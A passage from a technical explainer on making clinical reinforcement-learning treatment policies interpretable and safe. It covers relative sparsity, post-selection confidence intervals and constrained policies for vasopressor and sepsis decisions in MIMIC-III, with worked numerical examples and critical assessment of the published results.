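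The average distance doesn't show which patients would be treated differently or why, and a doctor would want to know both. Raising the probability of treatment from 0.3 to 0.5 for every patient gives an average of 0.082. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.86 for one patient in ten, and changing nothing for the rest, gives almost the same average, 0.081.

Comparing the weights of the two policies doesn't help much either, because training with a KL penalty tends to change all of them. Moving a probability from 0.30 to 0.31 adds only 0.00024 to the penalty, while moving it to 0.50, twenty times as far, adds about 350 times as much. Because small changes add almost nothing to the penalty, any weight whose adjustment seems beneficial will move a little. In the earlier blood-pressure decision, which uses nine measurements, the doctor would face nine small changes at once.

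### Relative sparsity

Weisenthal and colleagues point out that nobody has to justify a new policy to a robot, whereas doctors and patients need reasons. Their method, relative sparsity, aims for a policy that differs from the clinicians' in only a few weights. Both policies have the logistic form, with weights $b$ for the clinicians and $\beta$ for the learned policy. The objective is

$$J(\beta)=V(\beta)-\lambda\sum_{k}|\beta_k-b_k|,$$

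where $V(\beta)$ is the value of the learned policy, which they estimate by reweighting the recorded outcomes.

The absolute values make the difference sparse. They penalize even the smallest change to a weight at a rate of $\lambda$ per unit, so a weight moves only if changing it gains more than $\lambda$ per unit. Suppose $\lambda$ is 2, and changing the weight on blood pressure would at first gain 5 mmHg per unit, while changing the weight on platelet count would gain 0.5. The platelet weight then stays where the clinicians had it, and the blood pressure weight moves until a further change would gain only 2 mmHg per unit.

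This is a variant of the lasso, a standard statistical method that pulls weights towards zero to discard unhelpful variables. Weisenthal and colleagues instead pull them towards the clinicians' weights, so that the strictest setting reproduces current practice. In an ordinary lasso, a weight of zero on lactate would mean ignoring lactate, which would be a large change if doctors rely on it. The strictest setting would make every weight zero, and the policy would then give the drug to each patient with probability 0.5, whatever their condition.

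The method first estimates the clinicians' weights from the recorded treatments, then holds them fixed while fitting the learned policy. Fitting both together would shift the estimate of what doctors do towards what the algorithm recommends. The method also divides each measurement by its standard deviation, because otherwise the size of a weight, and hence its penalty, would depend on the measurement's units.

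A small example shows how one changed weight works. Take three measurements, each expressed in standard deviations from the average patient, and let the first be blood pressure. The clinicians' weights are $(-0.5,\,0.4,\,0.2)$ and the learned weights are $(0.1,\,0.4,\,0.2)$, so the penalty is $0.6\lambda$. Consider a patient with low blood pressure, whose measurements are $(-1,\,0.5,\,1)$:

- The clinicians' score is $0.5+0.2+0.2=0.9$, which gives a treatment probability of 0.71.
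- The learned policy's score is $-0.1+0.2+0.2=0.3$, which gives 0.57.

For a patient whose blood pressure is one standard deviation *above* average and who is otherwise the same, the probability rises from 0.48 to 0.62. A doctor can easily understand the whole change, because the new rule treats the other two measurements as before and only stops giving patients with lower pressure a higher probability.

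A new weight on blood pressure can be explained briefly, but it alters the treatment probability for nearly every patient, because every patient has a blood pressure. The probability changes most for patients with extreme readings.

### Why the changed weight has to shrink

Without a penalty, the value-maximising policy has treatment probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. If the expected final blood pressure is even a fraction of a millimetre higher with the drug than without it, treating all such patients gives a higher value than treating 90% of them. A logistic policy can only approach probabilities of 0 or 1. A score of 5 gives a probability of 0.993 and a score of 10 gives 0.99995, so the weights keep growing and the optimum lies at infinity. With the penalty, infinite weights would make the penalty infinite while the gain in value is limited, so Weisenthal and colleagues can prove that the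 solution is finite. *Inference for relative sparsity* (Weisenthal, Thurston and Ertefaie, 2023) explains that the infinite optimum is also an obstacle to constructing confidence intervals for the 2023 objective.

Statisticians usually regard the lasso's shrinkage as a drawback, because they want it to select the important variables without distorting their weights. In this setting shrinkage is useful, because it keeps the changed weight small enough for the clinicians' other considerations to count. If the penalty depended only on the *number* of changed weights, moving the pressure weight further would add no penalty, and the algorithm would push it towards infinity. If the weight in the example were 50 instead of 0.1, the patient with low pressure would have a score of $-49.6$ and almost no chance of treatment, and the patient with higher pressure would have a score of 50.4 and be almost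 certain to get the drug. The other two weights would still match the clinicians', but they would no longer affect anyone's treatment, so the policy would be practically the same as one that ignores those measurements.

### Choosing the strictness

To choose $\lambda$, Weisenthal and colleagues ask for two numbers: the lowest value that would be clinically acceptable, $V^{\min}$, and a target number of changed weights, $C$. A weight counts as changed if it differs from the clinicians' by more than a tolerance $\Delta$. If $D_\lambda$ is the number of changed weights at a given strictness, the rule is

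$$\lambda^*=\max\Big\{\underset{\lambda:\;V_\lambda\ge V^{\min}}{\arg\min}\;|D_\lambda-C|\Big\}.$$

In words, keep the settings whose value is high enough, find those that come closest to the target number of changes, and take the strictest of them. Suppose six settings give these (invented) results:

| $\lambda$ | Estimated final pressure (mmHg) | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.0 | 6 |
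| 1 | 61.0 | 3 |
| 2 | 60.0 | 1 |
| 3 | 59.2 | 1 |
| 4 | 58.0 | 1 |
| 6 | 57.5 | 0 |

With $V^{\min}=59$ and $C=1$, the rule gives $\lambda=3$. No policy with a single change reaches 60.5 mmHg, so if the doctors require at least that much, the rule gives $\lambda=1$, with three changes. They must then choose between a longer explanation and a smaller benefit.

Weisenthal and colleagues think the right balance depends on the stakes. A family doctor who prescribes a mild blood-pressure drug can watch its effect for weeks, so a policy with many changes may be acceptable. In intensive care, a mistake can kill within minutes, so a small gain from one clear change may be preferable to a large gain that is harder to check. Where there is no obvious target, they suggest setting $C$ to 1.

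The minimum value is harder to set well. Clinical guidelines might supply one, but in their analyses Weisenthal and colleagues used two standard errors above the clinicians' estimated value. As they note in *Inference for relative sparsity*, a standard error shrinks as the sample grows. Quadrupling the number of patients halves it, so in a large enough database a clinically trivial gain would meet the minimum. As alternatives, they suggest using the standard deviation of the clinicians' value or a percentage improvement. A minimum that doctors set in mmHg would avoid the problem.

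### What the method found

Weisenthal and colleagues first tried relative sparsity on simulated patients, where they knew the right answer. They generated 500 datasets of 1,000 patients, with nine measurements per patient. The simulated clinicians based their decisions on the first two measurements. The drug's effect also depended on these two, but much more on the second, which stood for blood pressure. The right answer was a decision rule that differed from the clinicians' rule in only one weight.

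The average final pressure rose from 67.60 mmHg under the clinician policy to 74.12 under the learned policy. The test was easy because the equations behind the simulation imply that the drug raised pressure by 36 mmHg on average, far more than anyone could expect from the decision in MIMIC-III. Treating everyone would have brought the average to about 81, so the learned policy achieved only roughly half of the possible gain because it was kept close to the clinicians' policy.

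The method changed the weight on the second measurement in 97% of the datasets and the weight on the first in 27%. It also changed each of the seven irrelevant weights in 10% to 12%. It met the target of exactly one change in more than half of the datasets, but the percentages add up to an average of two changes per dataset, of which 0.75 involved measurements that had no effect. A hospital has only one dataset, so even when the method changes the right weight, it could well change a wrong one too.

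The analysis of real data used the roughly 4,700 patients from MIMIC-III and the half-hour vasopressor decision. Because a single split into training and test data gave noisy results, Weisenthal and colleagues repeated the split 100 times and averaged the results. As they raised $\lambda$, the weight on platelet count soon returned to the clinicians' value with almost no loss. The weight on blood pressure stayed different from the clinicians' value the longest, and it was the only weight that differed in the policy they selected.

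The estimated final pressure was 57.46 mmHg under the clinician policy and 59.89 under the learned policy. The difference is more than two standard errors, and the higher figure is close to the 60 mmHg that Weisenthal and colleagues cite as enough to supply the vital organs. However, no patient was treated under the learned policy, and the 100 divisions of the data reuse the same patients, so averaging over them makes the result depend less on any single split but adds no evidence. The gain is also only 4% of the average pressure. The estimate multiplies each recorded pressure by a ratio of the two policies' probabilities, and these ratios should average 1. An average of 1.04 in the test data would be enough to produce nearly the whole gain.

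### A pressure weight with the wrong sign

The only weight that changed is the one on blood pressure, and the change is odd. The clinicians' weight is negative, so they are more likely to give the drug when the pressure is lower, as one would expect. In the policy that maximises the reward without any penalty, the weight is positive. That policy would treat everyone in this group of patients with low blood pressure, but would favour treatment most strongly for those whose pressure was *least* low. The selected policy's weight lies between the two, just above zero, so how far the pressure has fallen has almost no effect on its recommendations.

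Weisenthal and colleagues offer two explanations. One is the confounder mentioned earlier, the cause of the low pressure. Suppose that patients with sepsis start at 50 mmHg and gain 2 from the drug, while bleeding patients start at 57 and gain 6. An algorithm with data on pressure but not on cause will estimate a larger effect at higher pressures and favour treating those patients. Doctors may favour treating the patients with sepsis instead, since vasopressors are a standard treatment for sepsis and more controversial for bleeding. Adding the cause to the data is difficult because hospitals often record a diagnosis of sepsis only at the end of the stay, for billing, and not always accurately. Weisenthal and colleagues suggest that laboratory tests for infection might help.

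The other explanation is that the reward is too simple. A rise from 48 to 53 mmHg earns the same reward as a rise from 58 to 63, although the patient at 48 is probably in far more danger. Doctors who concentrate on the lowest pressures may be trying to prevent deaths, which the reward doesn't include. If no better reward is available, a cruder remedy is to lower $V^{\min}$, which moves the policy back towards the clinicians'.

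The form of the model suggests a third explanation, which Weisenthal and colleagues don't discuss. The positive sign may partly reflect the lack of a simpler way to raise the overall treatment rate. Their published formula has no constant term, and they divide each measurement by its standard deviation without subtracting the average. Blood pressure is then a positive number for every patient, so a larger weight on it makes treatment more likely for all of them. If the standard deviation were 10 mmHg, raising the weight by 0.2 would add 0.96 to the score of a patient at 48 mmHg and 1.16 to the score of a patient at 58 mmHg. Most of that increase is common to both patients, and only the difference of 0.2 favors treatment at higher pressures.

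*Inference for relative sparsity* also uses MIMIC-III but extends the decision to 45 minutes. Again, only the pressure weight changes, from −0.070 to 0.132, and its confidence interval is wide enough to include the clinicians' weight. Because the database, reward and scaling are the same as before, any of the three explanations could apply to this result too.

Relative sparsity did at least make the problem easy to see. A doctor who reads that the new policy differs only in giving less weight to very low blood pressure can object at once. If the same shift had been spread over nine weights, it might have gone unnoticed. This is a good reason to use the method to check a policy, even if the policy it produced here should not be followed.

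### Listing the situations where two policies differ

A doctor might find it more useful to know when to act differently than which weight has changed. *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2022) describes how two policies differ by stating that, from a given starting condition, doing one thing instead of another on reaching a certain situation will make a given outcome better, worse, or different in an unknown direction.

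They build such an explanation in four steps:

1. Find the states where the policies diverge. The most likely actions must differ, or have clearly different probabilities, and the likely next states must differ as well.
2. Group these states into regions that a short rule can describe, such as a range of values for two measurements.
3. Estimate how each policy affects the outcomes that the user cares about, which need not be the ones the algorithm maximised. If the current policy's estimate falls inside the confidence interval for the new one, the explanation calls the difference unknown.
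4. Follow the new policy from each starting condition and list the regions it passes through, in order, together with the expected differences in outcome.

The two patients in the earlier example show how this differs from comparing weights. For the patient with higher pressure, the treatment probability rises from 0.48 to 0.62, so the most likely action switches from withholding the drug to giving it. The explanation would list this case if the switch also changed the patient's likely next state. For the patient with low pressure, the probability falls from 0.71 to 0.57. Giving the drug is still the most likely action, so the explanation would list this case only if the threshold for a "clearly different" probability were below 0.14.

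Yao and colleagues also search for policies with short explanations. They count how often the new policy departs from the action that the current policy usually takes, and the expected count per patient must stay within a limit. This count is an imperfect measure of an explanation's length. Ten changed situations that each arise once in 5% of patients add only 0.5 to the expected count, while a single change that affects every patient once adds 1, even though its explanation is much shorter.

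Yao and colleagues tested the method on a toy problem with 11 states and on a simulated agent that crosses a flat area, collecting rewards on the way to a goal. In the navigation task, the user also wanted the agent to stay within a certain band. The best policy for reward alone needed three changes and spent less time in the band. When limited to two changes, the agent collected less reward but stayed in the band longer. These tests show that the search works where the researchers can model the environment accurately. They left healthcare to future work.

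Weisenthal and colleagues correctly object that a list of the situations where policies disagree doesn't explain why they disagree, since the weights behind them may all differ. But a doctor can't tell from a changed weight which patients will get a different treatment. A doctor deciding whether to adopt a policy would probably want both kinds of information.

### Changing treatment only at decision points

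A list of situations is more convincing if the records contain many similar patients for each one. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021) looks for states in which doctors treated similar patients differently. It trains a model to predict the doctors' actions and selects the states where the prediction fails despite enough similar cases. It then groups these decision points into a small number of regions and learns a policy only for those regions.

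*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a rule with a mathematical guarantee. In a given state, the policy may recommend a treatment only if it appears in the records at least $N_\wedge$ times for that state and its estimated value is at least the clinicians' average there. If no treatment qualifies, the policy defers to the doctor.

In the state used earlier to compare restriction methods, 120 of 200 patients received treatment A, 60 received B, 16 received C and 4 received D. The treatments' estimated values were 40, 45, 50 and 90, and the clinicians' average is 43.3. With a minimum of 20 cases, A and B are common enough, but only B beats the average, so the policy recommends B. With a minimum of 100, only A is common enough, and its value is below the average, so the policy defers.

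Unlike the count rule of Laroche and colleagues, this rule doesn't need the clinicians' probabilities to learn the policy, because a doctor who is told "no recommendation" carries on as usual. Evaluating the policy still requires those probabilities, or a trial in which the policy runs silently alongside normal care. Sharma and colleagues expect the few remaining changes to be easy for a clinician to review.

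### Whether doctors would accept a smaller change

The case for all these methods rests partly on the idea that doctors will adopt a policy more readily if it departs from their practice in only a few ways. The abstract of the 2023 paper on relative sparsity says the work promotes adoption, and Statistics Views' *Lay Abstract for Statistics in Medicine Article* lists easier bedside use as a benefit. In the paper itself, Weisenthal and colleagues only hypothesise that closeness and sparsity together promote adoption. They cite research suggesting that shorter explanations demand less mental effort, but they did not show the policy to any clinicians.

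Three years later the claim was still untested. *An adaptive variance estimator for relative sparsity* (Weisenthal, 2026) improves the estimate of how uncertain the weights are, and Weisenthal says only that such policies "might facilitate" safe adoption.

The hypothesis is plausible, but a short explanation can also give a doctor a clear reason to reject a policy. Under the MIMIC-III policy, intensive-care doctors would stop giving priority to the patients with the lowest blood pressure, and many would reasonably refuse. A study of adoption would therefore need to measure whether doctors accept good changes and reject bad ones, since a higher acceptance rate alone could mean that a simple explanation had made a poor policy more persuasive. Weisenthal and colleagues want the medical team to review any policy their method produces, and call for trials before it is used in routine care.

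## Measuring the uncertainty of a sparse change

The odd sign of the learned pressure weight could also be due to chance. The 2023 analysis could not rule this out, because Weisenthal and colleagues drew the error bands around the weights by repeatedly re-dividing the same patients, and offered them only as a visual aid. *Inference for relative sparsity*, by the same researchers (2023, revised February 2026), develops a proper confidence interval.

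### Why the first objective gives no usable interval

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true parameter in 95% of repeated samples, so the true parameter must be finite. The lasso penalty in the first objective keeps the weights finite, but it also pulls them towards the clinicians' weights. Re-estimating the weights selected for change without the penalty would remove this pull, but it would leave only the value to maximise, and the value has its optimum at infinite weights.

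The other obstacle is that the method would use the same patients' data both to choose the weight and to test it. Suppose none of nine weights should change and their estimates are independent. Each has a 5% chance of looking significantly different from the clinicians' weight, so the chance that at least one does is $1-0.95^9$, or 37%. A method that looks for the most promising weight will tend to pick one that looks different only by chance. *Valid post-selection inference* (2013) points out that classical intervals assume a strict separation between choosing a model and analysing the data, and that even undergraduate textbooks ignore this.

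Statisticians have several remedies. *Valid post-selection inference* widens every interval enough to allow for any way of choosing the variables. *Valid Post-Selection Inference in Robust Q-Learning* (Jones, Ertefaie and Strawderman, 2022) adapts a procedure of this type to treatment rules with several stages. *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (2013) instead works out how an estimate varies, given that the lasso selected it. Weisenthal and colleagues use a simpler remedy: they choose the weights on one half of the patients and estimate them on the other. Halving the data makes the standard errors about 1.4 times as large.

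### An objective with two penalties

To deal with the infinite weights, they add a KL term to the objective:

$$W(\beta)=V(\beta)-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\beta,b)-\lambda\sum_k w_k|\beta_k-b_k|,\qquad w_k=\frac{1}{|\tilde\beta_k-b_k|^{\delta}}.$$

As before, $V$ is the value, $b$ contains the clinicians' weights, and $\beta$ contains the learned weights. The pilot weights $\tilde\beta$ come from maximising only the first two terms.

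The KL term keeps the weights finite because it keeps growing after the value has almost stopped increasing. For a patient whom clinicians treat with probability 0.7, a learned score of 5 gives a treatment probability of 0.993 and a KL divergence of 0.90. Doubling the score to 10 raises the probability by less than 0.007, so the value can hardly improve, but the divergence rises to 2.39.

The setting $\gamma$ controls how close the learned policy stays to the clinicians' and how stable the estimates are. A small $\gamma$ makes the objective depend more on the estimated value, which is its noisiest part. The KL term is meant to take over pulling the weights towards the clinicians', leaving $\lambda$ to control how many weights change.

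The third setting, $\delta$, controls how much the penalty differs between weights. If the pilot moves one weight by 0.5 and another by 0.05, their penalty factors with $\delta=1$ are 2 and 20, so the second weight returns to the clinicians' value much more readily. With $\delta=2$ the factors are 4 and 400, and with $\delta=0$ both are 1, which gives the ordinary lasso penalty. A large $\delta$ therefore makes the penalty depend heavily on the pilot, which can be wrong. Weisenthal and colleagues warn that the adaptive penalty can behave unpredictably in finite samples, and recommend trying several values.

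The KL term also changes the interval's target to the best weight for a given $\gamma$, so a researcher who chooses a different $\gamma$ is estimating a different quantity.

### Choosing on one half, estimating on the other

The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the patients into two halves, and divide the first half again into a training quarter and a test quarter.
2. On the training quarter, estimate the clinicians' weights and the pilot weights. Then maximise the full objective for three values of $\gamma$, three of $\delta$ and ten of $\lambda$.
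3. Plot the results and choose a $\gamma$ and $\delta$ that give stable estimates. Take the largest $\lambda$ whose estimated value is at least one standard error above the clinicians'. The test quarter provides a separate estimate of the value.
4. On the untouched half, drop the $\lambda$ penalty and re-estimate only the selected weights, with the KL term still in place. Fix all the others at the clinicians' values, estimated on this same half.

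If only the weight on blood pressure changes, a patient's score in step 4 is the new weight times the blood pressure, plus the clinicians' weights times the other eight measurements. Ordinary sample splitting would drop those eight measurements, because they weren't selected.

For a single changed weight, the variance estimate is

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{1}{H^2}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i+Xq_i)^2,$$

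and the interval is the estimated weight plus or minus $1.96\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. $H$ measures how sharply the objective curves at its peak. If the peak is nearly flat, many weights do almost equally well and the interval is wide. The term $z_i$ is patient $i$'s direct influence on the learned weight. The term $Xq_i$ is the same patient's indirect influence through the clinicians' weights, which are themselves estimates.

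Weisenthal and colleagues also now divide their value estimate by the average of the probability ratios, so an average slightly above 1 no longer inflates the result.

### Coverage on simulated patients

To check the intervals, the researchers simulated 500 datasets, each with 500 patients in the estimation half. Each patient had two measurements, and the clinicians' true weights on them were −0.3 and 0.2. Treatment helped when the second measurement was negative and harmed when it was positive, so without a KL term the best second weight would be minus infinity. Because the researchers had written the reward, they could calculate the right answer for each $\gamma$ almost exactly.

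| | $\gamma=0.01$ | $\gamma=3$ | $\gamma=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True second weight | −6.33 | −0.13 | 0.03 |
| Average estimate | −6.35 | −0.13 | 0.03 |
| Share of intervals containing the true weight | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Average interval width | 2.82 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The estimates are accurate on average, and coverage is close to the intended 0.95. The small departures arise because the formula overstates the spread of the estimates by 18% at $\gamma=0.01$ and understates it by 6% at $\gamma=6$. Errors of that size would by themselves produce coverage of about 0.98 and 0.93, respectively.

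The true weight moves from −6.33 to 0.03 as $\gamma$ increases, so an interval around 0.03 can be valid even though the best unrestricted policy has a large negative weight.

The simulation tests the last step of the procedure under favourable conditions. The logistic model is correct, no variables are unobserved, and the second weight is always the one tested. The simulation does not measure how often the first half of the data would select the wrong weight, an error that is more likely with nine measurements than with two.

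### The interval for the pressure weight

The analysis of MIMIC-III extends the vasopressor decision to two stages. Clinicians decide at minute 15 and again at minute 30, and the reward is the sum of the blood pressures at minutes 30 and 45. The same weights apply to both decisions.

Weisenthal and colleagues give the cohort size as 11,715, but each half in their analysis contains 2,352 patients, which makes 4,704 in total. The 2023 study began with 4,715 patients, and the new paper mentions 11 who left the unit within 45 minutes. Subtracting them gives 4,704, so this is almost certainly the correct figure.

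The first half selected only the blood pressure weight. The second half, with $\gamma=25$, gave these estimates, shown with 95% intervals and with three of the eight fixed weights for comparison:

| Measurement | Clinicians' weight | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | −0.070 (−0.159 to 0.019) | 0.132 (−0.136 to 0.400) |
| Coma score | −0.585 (−0.679 to −0.490) | unchanged |
| Lactate | 0.426 (0.307 to 0.546) | unchanged |
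| Urine output | −0.300 (−0.478 to −0.122) | unchanged |

The learned interval is three times as wide as the clinicians' and contains both zero and the clinicians' estimate of −0.070, so it doesn't establish the sign of the learned weight or give clear evidence that the weight should differ from the clinicians'. Weisenthal and colleagues say only that the interval is much wider and lies further towards positive values.

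The two weights differ by 0.202, and a stricter comparison would use an interval for that difference. The paper doesn't report one, and it can't be calculated from the two separate intervals because both estimates come from the same patients and may be correlated. If the estimates were uncorrelated, the interval for the difference would run from about −0.08 to 0.48. It would exclude zero only if their correlation were above roughly 0.8.

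If the standard deviation of blood pressure is 10 mmHg, as in the earlier example, and clinicians would treat a patient at 57 mmHg with probability 0.5, the learned weight raises that probability to 0.76. The lower end of the interval would give 0.41 and the upper end 0.94. The records are thus compatible both with treating such patients somewhat less often than doctors do now and with treating nearly all of them.

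None of this shows that the clinicians' weight is right, because the interval also contains weights far from it. The clinicians' own interval barely includes zero, so it is uncertain whether doctors in this group gave the drug more readily at lower pressures. Their choices depended much more clearly on consciousness, lactate and urine output.

The 2023 analysis also found a positive sign, but this is not independent confirmation because the two studies use almost the same patients. The new interval also depends on a single division of the data, unlike the 2023 estimates. Weisenthal and colleagues suggest that a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the patients, could make better use of the records.

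### The 2026 variance estimator

Researchers choose $\gamma$ and $\delta$ partly from plots of each weight against $\lambda$, where a shaded band shows the weight's uncertainty. In *An adaptive variance estimator for relative sparsity* (May 2026), Weisenthal corrects these bands. The earlier bands used the formula for a freely estimated weight everywhere, even where a large $\lambda$ had returned the weight to the clinicians' value. There the band should show the uncertainty of the clinicians' weight, which can be much smaller.

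The new estimator accounts for which weights are selected at each $\lambda$. The variance of the selected weights reflects that the unselected ones are held at the clinicians' values, and the bands narrow as a weight approaches the clinicians' value. The change is visible mainly at small $\gamma$ in the simulations and in almost every panel of the MIMIC-III plots. The evidence is a visual comparison of plots, with no new coverage figures.

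The correction does not change the estimated weights, the variance of the value or the four-step procedure. The interval from −0.136 to 0.400 also remains valid, because it comes from the second half of the data, where the $\lambda$ penalty no longer applies. However, better bands could lead a researcher to choose a different $\gamma$ or $\delta$, and therefore a different policy.

The new bands rely on a theorem that, in very large samples, the adaptive penalty selects the right weights and their estimates follow a normal distribution. *On the Distribution of the Adaptive LASSO Estimator* (Pötscher and Schneider, 2008) showed that this approximation can be highly misleading in finite samples. In the paper's simplest case, the method shrinks an average $\bar y$ towards zero, returning exactly zero if $\bar y$ is within a threshold $\mu$ of zero and $\bar y-\mu^2/\bar y$ otherwise. With a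 threshold of 0.1, an average of 0.09 becomes 0 and an average of 0.2 becomes 0.15. If the true effect is near the threshold, repeated samples give a cluster of exact zeros and a separate spread of other values, which is far from a normal distribution. The proof is for linear regression, but relative sparsity uses the same kind of penalty, so the bands are best treated as a rough guide near the point where a weight starts to change.

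### Assumptions behind the intervals

The intervals are valid only if the logistic model of the clinicians' decisions is correct, its weights are the same at both stages, and earlier events affect those decisions only through the current measurements. Every patient must also have some chance of receiving either treatment. The calibration curve supports the logistic form, but it would not necessarily reveal a change in weights between minute 15 and minute 30.

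All patients must have the same number of stages, so Weisenthal and colleagues excluded anyone who left the unit within 45 minutes. This hardly matters with 11 exclusions. Over ten stages, many more patients would die or be discharged, and an analysis of those who remained could miss the patients for whom the decision mattered most. This is one reason the researchers stopped at two stages.

They also assume that a drug given in one 15-minute interval has no effect on blood pressure at the end of the next interval. Norepinephrine has a half-life of about 2.4 minutes, so just over 1% of a dose remains after 15 minutes. However, they say the assumption may be too simple, and the analysis combines norepinephrine with four other drugs.

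The most doubtful assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounding. A confidence interval covers only the error from having a limited number of patients. If the positive pressure weight arises because the records don't distinguish sepsis from bleeding, a hundred times as many patients would make the interval ten times narrower, but it would still be centered near the same misleading weight.

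## Setting limits on harm

Keeping a policy close to clinicians' practice protects only indirectly against a harm that the reward leaves out. When the records include that harm, researchers can set a separate limit on it.

### A ceiling and its price

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a second score to the usual problem. Each step produces a reward $r_t$ and also a cost $c_t$, which might be 1 if the patient's heart rhythm becomes irregular and 0 otherwise. The algorithm looks for the policy that solves

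$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le\kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the ceiling on expected harm. Suppose there is a single decision between three doses, and the ceiling is 5%:

| Dose | Benefit (points) | Patients with an irregular heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 2% |
| Medium | 58 | 6% |
| High | 62 | 14% |

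A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ turns the ceiling on harm into a penalty. The algorithm chooses the dose with the highest benefit minus $\lambda$ times the harm. When $\lambda$ is zero, it chooses the high dose. Moving from high to medium gives up 4 points of benefit and avoids 8 percentage points of harm, so the algorithm switches to the medium dose once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5. Moving from medium to low gives up 8 points of benefit and avoids 4 percentage points of harm, so it switches to the low dose only once $\lambda$ exceeds 2.

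The algorithm has to find the right penalty by itself. It commonly raises the penalty until the policy meets the constraint, as Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker explain in *Do No Harm* (2024). Suppose it changes the penalty by 0.1 for every percentage point of harm above or below the ceiling. The high dose is 9 points over, so the penalty rises to 0.9 and the algorithm switches to the medium dose. That dose is 1 point over, so the penalty rises by 0.1 each round until it passes 2 and the algorithm switches to the low dose. The low dose is 3 points under, so the penalty falls by 0.3 and the algorithm returns to the medium dose for three rounds. This cycle of three medium rounds and one low round then repeats. Giving the medium dose to 75% of patients and the low dose to 25% produces exactly 5% harm and a benefit of 56, the best that the ceiling allows.

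The final multiplier of 2 means that allowing one more percentage point of harm would add two points of benefit, and doctors can judge whether that would be worthwhile. In a weighted sum of objectives, researchers choose the weight on harm first and find out afterwards how much harm it permits.

Few doctors would accept choosing at random between two doses for identical patients. But real patients differ, so the penalty on harm can determine the dose for most of them without randomizing. The higher dose goes to those who gain more than 2 points of benefit per point of added risk. A more serious problem is that the best policy's estimated harm is usually exactly at the limit, so if that estimate is at all too low, the true harm exceeds the limit.

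### Averages and absolute rules

The ceiling in this example applies to an average, so a policy that exposed nine patients in ten to no risk and the tenth to a 50% risk would also meet it. Similarly, one very dangerous day can add as much to a stay's total risk as many slightly risky days.

Some rules, such as a maximum infusion rate, have to hold for every dose. A computer can enforce these rules because it controls the dose it recommends. Oxygen saturation depends on how the patient responds, so the computer can't guarantee that it stays above 92% in every patient. It can only limit how often saturation is likely to fall lower. An absolute dose limit also prevents the computer from recommending a higher dose for the rare patient who needs one.

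### A guarded policy for sepsis

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, combine a limit on harm with a limit on unfamiliar situations. Their method has three parts:

1. A patient model predicts what happens after a given dose by finding similar cases in the records and looking at their next state.
2. A classifier, which they call the guardian, estimates how densely the records cover each combination of condition and treatment. It flags a combination as unfamiliar if the density is below a threshold.
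3. A constrained algorithm learns by treating simulated patients from the model. It maximises the reward while keeping both the expected harm and the expected number of unfamiliar steps below their ceilings.

If $\hat g$ is 1 for an unfamiliar combination and 0 otherwise, the second ceiling is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_h\gamma^h\,\hat g(s_h,a_h)\Big]\le\bar c_g.$$

Limiting the average number of unfamiliar steps per stay also limits the share of stays that contain one. Without discounting, if stays average 0.05 unfamiliar steps, at most 5% of them can contain one, because each of those stays adds at least 1 to the total. Discounting gives later steps less weight, so the argument holds only if the discount factor is close to 1. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) has no such limit, so a series of ordinary treatments can still lead to an unfamiliar condition.

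Yan and colleagues prove that a policy will be safe for real patients with probability $1-2\beta-4\delta$ if it meets a ceiling lowered to allow for the model's errors. Here $\beta$ is the accepted risk of entering unfamiliar territory and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of an estimation failure. If both are 5%, this probability is only 70%. They assume that the density of the records varies smoothly and stays above a fixed minimum throughout the familiar region, which they call a strong assumption in general. They also treat the recorded changes in patients' conditions as effects of treatment, so unmeasured confounding would undermine the guarantee.

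The required margin is also far too large for the guarantee to apply to an actual hospital dataset. One part of it is

$$\frac{\gamma^{H+1}(2-\gamma)\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps for which the policy stays in familiar territory and $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of one step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 20 steps, the length of the stays in the study, this comes to about 8,200 times $c_{\max}$. The largest total cost possible is only 100 times $c_{\max}$, so no policy could meet a ceiling lowered by that much. A proof written for stays of fixed length would probably give a tighter result. As it stands, the theorem gives a reason to expect the method to work with enough data, and it doesn't certify the policy that Yan and colleagues tested.

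The evaluation used 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. The policy chose continuous doses of fluid and vasopressor every four hours. The harm limits concerned oxygen saturation below 92% and urine output below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour. The reward was 1 divided by the SOFA score, so the same improvement in SOFA raises the reward far more in mild cases than in severe ones. A fall from 2 to 1 raises it by 0.5, while a fall from 12 to 11 raises it by less than 0.008.

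| Policy | Agreement with clinicians | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | 6.32% |
| CQL | 78.9% | 4.86% |
| Harm limits without the guardian | under 0.01% | could not be computed |
| Guardian without harm limits | 57.1% | 2.32% |
| Guardian and harm limits | 54.9% | 1.38% |

Without the guardian, the policy drifted so far from the records that its simulated stays became unstable. Adding the harm limits to the guardian had a modest effect. The full method reduced the share of states with low urine output by 19.6%, compared with 19.0% for the guardian alone. It reduced states with low oxygen by about half, and the rest could remain because the ceiling applies to an average.

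The mortality figures are hard to believe. The evaluation used the same kind of nearest-neighbour model as the training, built from the complete dataset. If that model wrongly predicts that a treatment is harmless, the policy learns to use the treatment and then scores well for using it. Every policy with a mortality estimate had lower estimated mortality than the clinicians, including a CQL variant that increased treatment in only 4% of the cases where oxygen or urine output had fallen too low. This suggests that the simulated patients may survive more easily than real ones would.

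### Capping sedatives for burn patients

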